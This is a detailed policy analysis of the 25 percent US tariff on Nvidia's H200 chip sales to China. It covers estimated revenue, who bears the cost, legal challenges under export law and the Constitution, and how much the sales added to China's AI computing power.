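Twenty-five percent of $2.4 billion is $600 million. That is the likely upper limit for the quarter, because it assumes that every chip passed through the United States and incurred the tariff on its full sale price.

The last assumption is the weakest. Trump spoke of a 25 percent share of sales, but a tariff applies to the value of goods when they enter the country. US customs law normally bases that value on the price in the sale that brings the goods into the United States. If that is the sale to the Chinese customer, the duty is 25 percent of what the customer pays. If it is Nvidia's purchase from its manufacturers, the value is much lower because it excludes Nvidia's profit and may exclude US design work.

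Nvidia's company-wide gross margin of 72.4 percent gives a rough idea of the difference. At that margin, chips that sold for $2.4 billion would have cost Nvidia about $660 million, and the 25 percent duty on that cost would be about $165 million.

| Case | Value of the chips | Duty at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter's sales, taxed at cost | $660 million | $165 million |
| One quarter's sales, taxed at sale price | $2.4 billion | $600 million |
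| All 580,000 approved H200s, taxed at sale price | $15.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Huang's estimate of the Chinese market, for one year | $100 billion | $25 billion |

The first two cases are estimates of what the government might have received, while the other two show what it could have hoped to receive. None includes AMD's MI325X, which would add to the total if AMD sold any in China. Customs records could show how much the government actually received, because chips that owe this duty enter under their own tariff code, 9903.79.01. There was never such a record for the 15 percent charge on the H20.

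Even the upper estimate is small compared with federal revenue, which is more than $5 trillion a year, or roughly $600 million an hour. The 25 percent charge on sales of every approved H200 would have raised less than seven hours' worth of that revenue, and the same charge on Huang's $100 billion market would have added about half a percent to annual receipts.

The charge raised far more than the H20 charge, which would have brought in about $9 million on all of Nvidia's licensed sales in its financial year. But the sums are too small for revenue alone to justify changing policy on advanced chips. They may still have mattered politically, since Trump could tell critics that the country was getting something for the sales.

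### Who bears the cost

The importer pays the duty to US Customs, but it can try to recover the money from the Chinese buyer. Suppose the duty applies to the full sale price. If Nvidia kept its price at $27,000, it would have $20,250 left after the duty. To keep $27,000, it would have to charge $36,000, a third more.

How much Nvidia can add to the price depends on each side's alternatives. A Chinese company could buy Huawei's chips or rent computing power abroad, and the easier these are, the less extra it will pay for an H200. The remote-access rule of November 2026 made renting harder, which would strengthen Nvidia's position if it resumed sales. Nvidia has little reason to accept a lower price from China if American customers will pay full price for the same chip, or for another chip that uses the same factory capacity.

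Huang told the committees, "Of course, we would like it to be lower," which suggests that Nvidia expected to bear at least part of the charge. A seller that could pass on the whole charge without losing customers would not care much about the rate. Nvidia could also afford to pay. At a 72.4 percent gross margin, a 25 percent charge on $100 million of sales would cut gross profit by about a third, from $72.4 million to $47.4 million. If customs officers instead based the duty on what the chips cost to make, it would be only about $7 million.

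American companies that buy the H200 for their own use are exempt from the charge, so its cost falls on some combination of Nvidia's shareholders and its Chinese customers. If Chinese buyers pay more, the charge slightly reinforces the original controls by making American computing power more expensive in China. But it also helps Huawei compete, like the charge on the H20.

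## Is it legal to charge for an export license?

No court is known to have ruled on either charge by early December 2026. The 15 percent charge is easier to challenge, because Congress has banned fees for export licenses and the administration never named a law that allowed this one. The administration collects the 25 percent charge as an import tariff, which gives it a legal basis and a better defense against the fee ban. But the tariff can also be challenged, because the chips now ship from the United States, the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Congress wrote the tariff law to deal with harmful imports. The companies that pay have the clearest right to sue, but suing would put their licenses at risk.

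### The ban on license fees

ECRA's fee ban is a single sentence, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (official text, GovInfo). According to the Congressional Research Service, no court seems to have interpreted it, so both sides have to argue from the wording.

Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that both charges break this rule. Dong reasons that a percentage of sales is a fee, and that the 15 percent applied to exactly the sales the licenses allowed. Trump's own account supports this view. He said he wanted Nvidia to pay because he was releasing it from a restriction.

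The government could argue that it never charged for the licenses. A BIS official denied that the payment was a condition of the licenses, and Nvidia told investors only that officials had expressed an "expectation". In August 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it follows the rules the government sets, according to TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle*, but no published rule required this payment. The government's defense works only while the payment is voluntary, which would be hard to maintain if BIS withdrew a license because a company had not paid.

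The government could also argue that the ban covers only fees for handling an application. "Submission, processing, or consideration" describes that handling, and the sentence comes right after a passage urging BIS to decide most applications within 30 days. But Congress is unlikely to have intended this reading, because it would bar BIS from charging $50 to read an application while letting it demand a quarter of the sales revenue to approve it.

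Collecting the money at customs makes the government's case stronger. The January 2026 licensing rule does not mention a payment, and the tariff rests on a different statute. Defenders can cite the Congressional Research Service, which explains that the tariff might apply to some chips that stay in the United States and would not apply to American-made chips sold to China. A company could therefore owe the tariff without seeking a license, or get a license without owing the tariff.

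Opponents rely on the words "in connection with", which arguably stop the government from using any other statute to charge for a license under ECRA. Dong calls the separation between tariff and license "formal, not functional", because the government has only changed where it collects the money. Trump described the arrangement as allowing the exports but "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value".

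Huang added to this evidence in December 2026 when he testified, according to Cameron, about a licensing arrangement that let Nvidia ship its chips to China in return for payment. Describing the interview with Nvidia's general counsel, Meeks went further and said that Trump "designed a way to get around the Constitution" (quoted in Palmer (2026), *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*). The committee's Republican majority did not include the legality of the payments in its five main points from that interview. Huang's transcript is public, so it is better evidence than either party's summary.

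Both the president and the company that pays have described the money as payment for permission to export. A court might still give more weight to the official documents. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries largely on the basis of its official justification, despite his public statements about Muslims.

### What counts as a tax on exports

The Export Clause of the Constitution reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates wanted the clause in 1787 because their states depended on selling crops abroad. Congress could repeal the Export Control Reform Act's ban on license fees, but it cannot authorize a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

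Courts have applied the clause to several charges that did not look like simple export taxes.

| Case | Charge | Result for exports |
|---|---|---|
| *Pace v. Burgess* (1876) | 25 cents for a stamp on each package of tobacco to be exported | Allowed |
| *Thames & Mersey* (1915) | Stamp tax on marine insurance policies | Unconstitutional |
| *Peck v. Lowe* (1918) | Income tax on a company that mainly exported goods | Allowed |
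| *IBM* (1996) | Tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers | Unconstitutional |
| *United States Shoe* (1998) | 0.125 percent of the value of cargo using American ports | Unconstitutional |
| *Trafigura* (2022) | Less than 10 cents on each barrel of exported crude oil | Unconstitutional |

The Supreme Court decided all of these except *Trafigura*, which came from the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

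In *Thames & Mersey*, the tax fell on insurance policies rather than on goods. The Court struck it down as applied to exports because it considered insurance "an integral part of the exportation", so taxing the policy was in effect taxing the export. The Court upheld the income tax in *Peck v. Lowe* because it applied to all kinds of income and did not fall on goods during export or because of their export.

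In *IBM*, the Court refused the government's request to abandon *Thames & Mersey* and allow taxes that treat exports and domestic goods alike. This weakens one defense of the 25 percent tariff, that it might also apply to some chips for American use. If the tariff is really a tax on goods in the course of export, also taxing a few other chips would not make it legal.

The government may charge exporters for a service it provides. The stamps in *Pace v. Burgess* helped officials keep track of tobacco exempt from domestic tax, and their price did not depend on the amount or value of the tobacco in the package. In *United States Shoe*, the government defended its port charge as a similar user fee, to pay for harbor maintenance. The Court disagreed because the charge was based on the value of a ship's cargo, which is a poor measure of how much the ship uses the harbor.

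The charge in *Trafigura* went into a fund for cleaning up oil spills. Dong explains that the Fifth Circuit considered whether the amount depended on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely the charge was connected to government services. The court concluded that the charge was a tax.

Neither chip charge is likely to qualify as a user fee, since both are a percentage of value. If Nvidia halved the price of a $27,000 H200, and customs officers based the duty on that price, the duty would fall from $6,750 to $3,375, but BIS would still have to review the same application and the laboratory would still run the same test. The laboratory is also independent, so the testing is not a government service. The clearest service an exporter gets from BIS is the review of its application, and ECRA bans fees for that. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration does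 not appear to have claimed that the tariff is a user fee.

### Chips from Taiwan and chips through the United States

The government's best defense of the 15 percent charge under the Export Clause is that the clause protects goods "exported from any State", and an H20 that goes straight from Taiwan to China never enters a US state. Dong acknowledges that some cases suggest the clause covers only goods leaving American soil, though the Supreme Court has not settled the point.

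The wording of the Export Clause concerns where goods come from, and chips made in Taiwan do not come from a U.S. state. Many early critics nonetheless assumed that the clause applied. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, called the 15 percent charge an export tax in effect and said it appeared to be unconstitutional. Opponents could argue that Washington regulates these shipments under its export laws, so it should not be able to deny that they are exports when it taxes them. But regulating the shipments does not make them exports from a state.

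Routing H200s through an American laboratory gave the government an import to tax, but it also strengthened the Export Clause objection because the chips then leave from a state.

The government can answer that the charge is an import duty, because customs officers collect it when the chip arrives and a manufacturer could avoid it by making the chip in the United States. The ban on refunds does not make it an export tax, because importers can reclaim duty on re-exported goods only if Congress allows it.

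This defense is weakened by the fact that the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it before they can go to China, so they are arguably already on their way abroad when they arrive. Identical chips for American use are exempt, which brings the charge close to what the Supreme Court described in *Peck v. Lowe*, a tax on goods because they are intended for export. The objection looks stronger than the defense, although no court has considered an import tariff quite like this one.

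### Does the tariff "adjust imports"?

The administration never claimed that Section 232 authorized the 15 percent charge, which was not a charge on imports. Section 232 is the only legal authority for the 25 percent tariff.

Under the law, the commerce secretary investigates whether a product is entering the country "in such quantities or under such circumstances" that it threatens national security. If the secretary finds a threat, the president may "adjust the imports" to remove it.

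In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), several states and utility companies challenged fees that President Gerald Ford had set for licenses to import oil. They argued that Section 232 let the president limit the quantity of imports but not charge for them. The Supreme Court upheld the fees but warned that its decision did not approve every measure with a remote effect on imports.

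*Algonquin* shows that a president can raise money under Section 232, even through something called a license fee. But Ford's fees were meant to reduce dependence on foreign oil and were charged for permission to import it, while the chip tariff is tied to permission to export goods.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Trump had imposed tariffs under this 1977 law, which lets the president regulate foreign trade and finance in an emergency. The Court contrasted it with Section 232, which does authorize duties. The decision therefore ended many of Trump's other tariffs but left the chip tariff in place. The Court had no reason to decide whether the chip tariff adjusts imports.

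The exemptions for domestic use make that hard to show, and the testing rule brings in chips that would not otherwise enter the country. If anything, the two measures together increase imports. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the administration as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" rather than imposing tariffs to adjust imports.

The timing adds to the doubt, because Trump announced the first version of the arrangement in August 2025, four months before Commerce finished the report that was supposed to justify the tariff. The law requires Commerce to publish the report but sets no deadline. The report did not appear to be public in late March 2026, so outsiders could not check whether the investigation had found any threat from chips that were only passing through the United States.

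Defenders can reasonably reply that the tariff gives companies some reason to build in the United States, because H200s made there could be sold to China without the duty. Some imports for Americans might also be taxable, since the commerce secretary has to decide whether domestic uses not already on the list of exemptions qualify. Courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway under tariff laws, but in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The Congressional Research Service thinks that decision may reduce the leeway for tariffs too.

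The tariff is a weak incentive to build factories. A new chip plant takes years to build, and BIS could end H200 sales to China at any time. Few companies would move production to avoid a duty on sales that might have ended by the time the plant opened.

### Who may impose a tax

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so the president can collect money from companies only if Congress has authorized it. The administration has not pointed to any law that authorizes the 15 percent charge.

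Dong relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had charged cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to help pay for regulating them. The Supreme Court held that an agency could charge a company for a specific benefit, but that a wider charge to raise money would look like a tax. It interpreted the agency's fee law narrowly to avoid that problem. The chip charge has a weaker legal basis, because the FCC at least had a law that allowed fees.

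*Learning Resources* strengthened this argument. The Court found that the president's power to regulate imports under the emergency law did not include a power to tax them. By the same reasoning, the president's power to control exports under ECRA should not include a power to charge for them, even without the fee ban. Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, made a similar argument against Trump's $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. The Chamber had lost in a lower court and was appealing.

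Congress has passed laws that let the government sell the right to use radio frequencies or drill for oil on federal land. Supporters of the charge might compare an export license to these permissions, and the comparison reflects Trump's view that the public should get something in return when the government allows the exports. But Congress has not authorized the sale of export licenses. It could do so by removing the fee ban, though any charge would still be subject to the Export Clause.

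For the 25 percent charge, the answer depends on whether the tariff adjusts imports, as Section 232 requires. If it does, Congress has authorized the tax, and in *Algonquin* the Supreme Court rejected the claim that Section 232 gives away too much of Congress's power. If it does not, calling the charge a tariff does not authorize it, because the Court has said that a tax's practical effect matters more than its name.

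### Why ordinary lawsuits do not work

People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that agencies have not properly explained and generally requires agencies to seek public comment before issuing rules. ECRA exempts the work BIS does under it from those provisions, according to the official text on GovInfo. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption, according to the National Academies Press. A company therefore cannot sue simply because BIS made an unreasonable licensing decision.

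Courts can still intervene when an agency clearly exceeds its powers and violates a specific, mandatory ban. Dong argues that the fee ban is such a ban. In two earlier cases against BIS, the challengers failed because they could not identify a specific command that the bureau had violated.

This route works better against the 15 percent charge than the 25 percent charge. A direct payment to the government for a license would plainly violate the fee ban, if the challenger could prove that the payment was required. For the 25 percent tariff, the government can argue that the ban's phrase "in connection with" is open to interpretation. If a court finds that argument plausible, the violation is no longer clear.

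Dong concludes from *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that courts could also hear constitutional claims that the charges are unauthorized taxes or violate the Export Clause. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed a former CIA employee to bring constitutional claims over his dismissal even though the law left such decisions to the agency's director.

Importers can also challenge the tariff itself. Trump imposed it under Section 232, so ECRA's exemption does not directly protect it. Such cases normally go to the Court of International Trade in New York, where exporters won refunds of the port charge in *United States Shoe*.

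### Who could sue

A challenger in federal court needs standing, which means it must show that it has suffered or is about to suffer a concrete harm, that the government's action caused the harm, and that a court could remedy it.

Nvidia and AMD would meet this test most easily if they paid. They have little reason to sue, because the government could respond to losing by refusing the licenses. According to Cameron, Huang told the House committees that "we appreciate the opportunity to engage in the Chinese market".

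Waiting for a friendlier president before suing may not work either. An importer generally has two years to bring this kind of claim in the trade court, so the deadline for duties Nvidia paid in the autumn of 2026 would fall in the autumn of 2028, a few months before Trump's term ends.

Dong therefore looks for plaintiffs among the companies and governments that the sales affect.

| Possible plaintiff | Harm it could claim | Main difficulty |
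|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers, such as Huawei | Lost sales to Nvidia and AMD | A US court might cancel only the charge, which would make their rivals cheaper |
| Cloud companies, such as Oracle | Chinese customers buy chips instead of renting computing power | The November 2026 rule already limits these rentals |
| American AI developers | Stronger Chinese competitors | They must show that the licensed chips caused the harm |
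| American chip buyers | Higher prices or longer waits | The licensing rule has conditions to protect US supply |
| Chinese chip buyers | Higher prices because of the charge | They want the chips and may fear losing access |
| States that tax Nvidia | Less taxable profit | Without the deal, there might be no profit from these sales to tax |

Most of these harms come from the licenses, not the payments. Dong connects the two by arguing that the government would not have granted the licenses without the money, so anyone harmed by the exports can challenge the charge. The theory has some support. A federal appeals court allowed oil companies to challenge an environmental rule because the rule helped biofuel makers, their competitors.

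The connection between the payment and the license is harder to prove for the H20 than for the H200. Washington had promised the H20 licenses before anyone publicly mentioned a payment, so a judge could conclude that the exports would have gone ahead anyway. For the H200, Trump announced the permission and the payment together.

Even then, a court might strike down the charge but leave the licenses in place. An American AI company would be no better off if its Chinese competitors received the same chips at a lower price. To get useful relief, the company would have to persuade the court that the licenses are invalid without the illegal payment.

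States have a different problem, because the government would argue that they gained from the deal overall. California taxes corporate profits at 8.84 percent, on the share of a company's income that matches its share of sales in the state. If the 25 percent charge cost Nvidia $600 million and a tenth of its sales counted as Californian, the state would lose about $5.3 million in tax. But at Nvidia's company-wide margin, the $2.4 billion of H200 sales would still leave it with more than $1.1 billion in gross profit after the charge.

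Timing also made it hard to show harm. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by February 24, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). A competitor suing in the spring would have had to predict its losses, and one suing in December, after Nvidia had stopped shipping, would have to show that sales were likely to resume.

### Shareholders go to court in Delaware

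Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company, rather than the government, on January 14, 2026, the day Trump signed the tariff proclamation. Montgomery (2026) reported in *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* that they alleged unlawful agreements with the White House and the Commerce Department, and possible conflicts of interest at Nvidia. They argued that ECRA bars the government from requiring the payments, but they asked the Delaware court only for access to company records, not an end to the arrangement.

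Delaware law lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. In an earlier case under this law, a Delaware court ordered Nvidia to give records to shareholders, as described in the appeal, *NVIDIA Corporation v. City of Westland Police and Fire Retirement System*.

If Nvidia's general counsel did warn that the H20 payment had no legal basis, as Meeks says, shareholders would want records showing what the directors did with that advice. They could later use those records to sue the directors for harming the company. But a judge can order Nvidia to hand over the records without deciding whether the charges are legal. Even a suit against the directors might not settle that question, because ECRA bans charging a fee but does not clearly ban paying one.

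Investors sued again in November 2026, over different issues. One suit accused Nvidia of misleading shareholders about the risks from Huang's alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. The other accused directors and executives of ignoring warning signs and profiting from insider trading, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. Neither suit is known to challenge the export charges.

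Shareholders of another chipmaker, Intel, have sued Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Intel's chief executive over the sale of a stake in the company to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. That case involves company shares, not export licenses, so it is unlikely to produce a ruling on ECRA's fee ban.

Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees, which write tax law, opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia after Huang resigned. They can gather evidence about how the charges came about, but they cannot declare them illegal. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether a president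 can make such arrangements.

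## Did selling the chips weaken US security?

The H200 sales added little to China's AI computing power in 2026. The chips that Nvidia delivered before it stopped shipping in November provided 1 to 3 percent of the computing power that Chinese companies could use, far less than they rented abroad or obtained through smuggling. If every H200 that BIS had approved by May had arrived, the share would have been between an eighth and a fifth. In December 2025, some analysts had warned that the sales would add much more. Most of the difference arose because the Chinese government kept the chips out for much of the year.

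### What the sales could have done

The H200 was better than any chip China could make. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares it with Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C. On paper, the H200 had about 32 percent more processing power, which matters most for training AI models, and 50 percent more memory bandwidth, which matters most for running them.

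The gap was probably wider in practice, because Huawei's software was less reliable. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites a test by researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory. They found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same processing power as the H200 but slower memory.

The H200 also had almost seven times the processing power of the H20. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a ratio of 13, but its figure for the H200 includes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the chip's theoretical speed.

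The H200 was also not far behind the chips American laboratories were using. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, chips of the H200's generation still powered 18 of the 20 largest publicly documented AI computing clusters. It calculated that a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster by buying more H200s, at about 50 percent higher cost, and expected the Chinese government to cover part of the extra cost.

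If buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, the harm depends mainly on how many they can get. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the key question was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calculates the most that China could buy under BIS's January rule, which caps sales of each chip at half the number sold for use in the United States. It estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s worldwide and that AMD had sold enough MI325Xs to equal another 97,000. About 85 percent had gone to American customers. China could therefore buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 that CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. BIS approved about two-thirds of the maximum number of H200s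 within six months.

McGuire assumed much larger sales, of 3 million H200s in 2026. Those chips would have given China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. BIS's cap later ruled out sales on this scale, but the assumption was plausible. The chips would have been about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia would make that year, whereas China had provided 20 to 25 percent of the company's revenue before the controls. Companies later asked BIS for permission to sell China 3.4 million chips.

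The Institute for Progress expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports and no smuggling. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The result depends on Chinese demand and on whether American developers use a fast 4-bit mode that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have and the H200 lacks. However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the sales, because the scenarios with H200 exports also include some smuggling, unlike the baseline.

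*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues instead that China did not need H200s to compete. It puts China's share of the world's computing capacity at about a quarter, against 44 percent for the United States, and says Chinese data centers had capacity to spare. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022 about 10 percent of AI computing power has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. ITIF probably also counted data centers without advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's figures are more useful here because ordinary servers are a poor substitute for H200s.

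### What the shipments did

*What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November 2026. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China would amount to about 89,000 chips at an assumed price of $27,000 each. Both figures could be right, because the buyers may have installed many of their chips in other countries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each Chinese company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

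Analysts measure a country's total computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would provide the same processing power. An H200 counts as one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates for China from the spring of 2026: 2.7 million from counting chips and 2.8 million from estimating how much work they do. By October, the Institute for Progress had estimated 4.6 million, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) in the Russian trade publication ServerNews. The increase probably reflects both real growth and a difference in method, so the table uses the lowest and highest totals.

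| H200s (or equivalent) | Number | Compared with 4.6 million | Compared with 2.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated to have entered mainland China | 40,000 | 0.9 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Implied by Nvidia's sales | 89,000 | 1.9 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Approved by BIS, December to May | 580,000 | 12.6 percent | 21 percent |
| Maximum under the January rule | 890,000 | 19 percent | 33 percent |
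| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million | 65 percent | 111 percent |

Nvidia's licensed H20 sales add little. They came to roughly 5,000 chips, each with 15 percent of an H100's processing power, or about 750 H100-equivalents. The table leaves out AMD's chips, except in the maximum under the January rule. It also understates the H200's value for running models, because the H200's faster and larger memory lets it run some models up to twice as fast as an H100. Counting each H200 twice would raise the 89,000 to 178,000, still under 4 percent of the higher total.

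Chinese companies got far more computing power from rented and smuggled chips than from the H200 sales. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, they were renting about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers in 2026, at least 11 times what the H200 sales provided. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

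Huawei also supplied more computing power than the H200 deliveries. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, and its flagship has about half the performance of an H100. That suggests annual production equivalent to around 750,000 H100s, so the H200 deliveries equaled three to six weeks of Huawei's production.

The Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to grow by another 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access prevents even 5 percent of that growth, it will offset all the H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold.

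National totals don't always show how much a shipment helps a single laboratory. Several internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, which are useful for experiments and for serving customers, but none could have trained a leading model on those chips alone. The largest data center operating in late 2025, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

Totals are also a poor guide to military risk, because an army can do a lot with a few thousand chips. CNAS warned that once chips were in China, a buyer could easily pass them to someone else or let military users access them over the internet. It cited research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that almost three-quarters of the organizations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

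Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list of alleged military companies only after BIS had cleared their licenses. This partly excuses BIS, but it also makes a buyer's status at approval weak evidence of who will use the chips later. No delivered H200 is known to have reached the Chinese military. If the military wanted such chips, it could probably also have got them from smugglers.

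### Would selling keep China dependent on Nvidia?

The best argument for selling the chips is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, its own programming software, and AI developers around the world write their code for it. A Chinese laboratory with plenty of H200s has little reason to switch. Without them, it has to adapt its models to Huawei's chips and help Huawei fix its software, and the laboratory's purchases fund Huawei's next design. Huawei could eventually sell a mature product to the rest of the world, and Washington would have lost both the Chinese market and the power to withhold something China needs. Nvidia would also have less profit to spend on research.

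The H200 suits this strategy because it is good enough to compete with Huawei's chips but worse than what American companies buy. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* relays a Bloomberg report that White House officials were concerned about Huawei's progress, including its CloudMatrix 384 system. The system links hundreds of 910C chips to make up for the weakness of each one.

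But H200 sales can deny Huawei revenue only if they replace sales of Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress argued that they would not, because Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so any Ascend chip that one company passed up for an H200 would be sold to another. The figures for 2026 support this. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, and ServerNews cites Epoch AI's view that the main obstacle to higher output is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Losing some customers would therefore not have slowed Huawei much.

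The strategy also needed Beijing's cooperation, but in June 2026 Chinese officials were drafting a $295 billion national network of AI data centers that would use 80 percent domestic chips, according to James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Huawei had said in February that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. In September it brought forward the release of its Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027. The Institute for Progress had not expected any Huawei chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027.

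Supporters of the sales can fairly say that the strategy was never properly tested because so few chips arrived. But Beijing can limit imports indefinitely, which gives China some of the computing power without making it dependent on US chips.

Critics of the sales also misjudged Beijing. The largest forecasts of harm assumed that China would be willing to buy the chips. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers because China had no equivalent and had not restricted them. McGuire thought China's refusal to import the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but when Washington offered better chips, China blocked those too for more than half a year.

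Chinese developers remained dependent on American technology, but licensed sales contributed little to that dependence. The Institute for Progress forecasts that about 65 percent of the computing power available to China in 2027 will come from chips designed in the United States, most of them rented or smuggled. If the remote-access rule stops Chinese developers from renting Nvidia's chips, they will have a stronger reason to move to Huawei's, and the argument for selling them H200s will be better than it was in December 2025.

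The claim about research money is weak at the volumes Nvidia sold. In one quarter of early 2025, the company's revenue was about $45 billion. The $2.4 billion from H200 sales, before the 25 percent charge, would have been roughly 5 percent of that, and Nvidia has grown since. The $100 billion a year that Huang hoped for would matter much more, but it would require far larger exports than BIS's cap allows.

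### What Chinese laboratories lack

McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Some Chinese commentators agree. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp in China, which argues that the country will be at a serious disadvantage to the United States unless it acquires the best processors it can. The requests for 3.4 million chips are also hard to reconcile with ITIF's claim that China had capacity to spare, although companies may have asked for more than they needed.

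Chinese chipmakers are shorter of memory than of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which McGuire cites, estimated that Huawei could have had as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would have finished only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Each H200 contains six stacks of an advanced type of this memory, HBM3e, which the United States does not let companies sell to China separately. Selling the H200 therefore supplies China with the memory it is short of, in a chip better than its own.

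It is less certain how much a shortage of computing power slows China. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power as China for training AI, yet the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small gap could support selling chips, on the grounds that withholding them achieves little, but it is at least as reasonable to conclude that Chinese laboratories, already this close with so few chips, might draw level if they had more.

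### Did China's chips come at the expense of American buyers?

TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 and newer Blackwell chips with the same manufacturing process, and both need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. All three were in short supply. TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and SK Hynix, which supplies about 60 percent of the memory, had sold its entire output for 2026. BIS's rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China would not reduce American supply, and CNAS doubted that any exporter could honestly do so given these shortages. The rule does not protect buyers in allied countries.

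The shortage persisted. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) reports that chip production was limiting how fast companies could add computing power. During such a shortage, a chip sold to a Chinese buyer usually means one fewer for another buyer, unless it comes from old stock.

The amounts were small, however. Somala and Bye expect Nvidia to make about 6 million chips in 2026, so 89,000 H200s are about 1.5 percent of its output. The 580,000 that BIS approved would have been nearly 10 percent. American buyers could have lost more than China gained if Nvidia built H200s for Chinese orders that Beijing then blocked. If the unconfirmed estimate of 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong is right, a tenth of a year's production is sitting idle.

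Shortages also weaken the argument about research money, since Nvidia could have used the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers. Nvidia might still profit from the extra demand. TechInsights suggested that competition from Chinese buyers could let Nvidia raise its prices enough to at least offset the 25 percent charge. American companies, though exempt from the charge, would then pay part of it indirectly.

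### Does the payment change the risk?

Charging a fee does not make an unsafe sale safe, and there is no need for one if the sale is already safe. But few exports are entirely safe or plainly dangerous, and a fee could compensate the public for the risk that usually remains after BIS has imposed its conditions. Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms others, such as pollution, by the amount of the harm, so that companies go ahead only when the activity is worth more than the damage. If officials expected each H200 sold to China to do $5,000 of harm to US security, the duty of $6,750 on a $27,000 chip would more than cover it. If they expected $50,000 of harm, the duty would be much too low and BIS should refuse the license.

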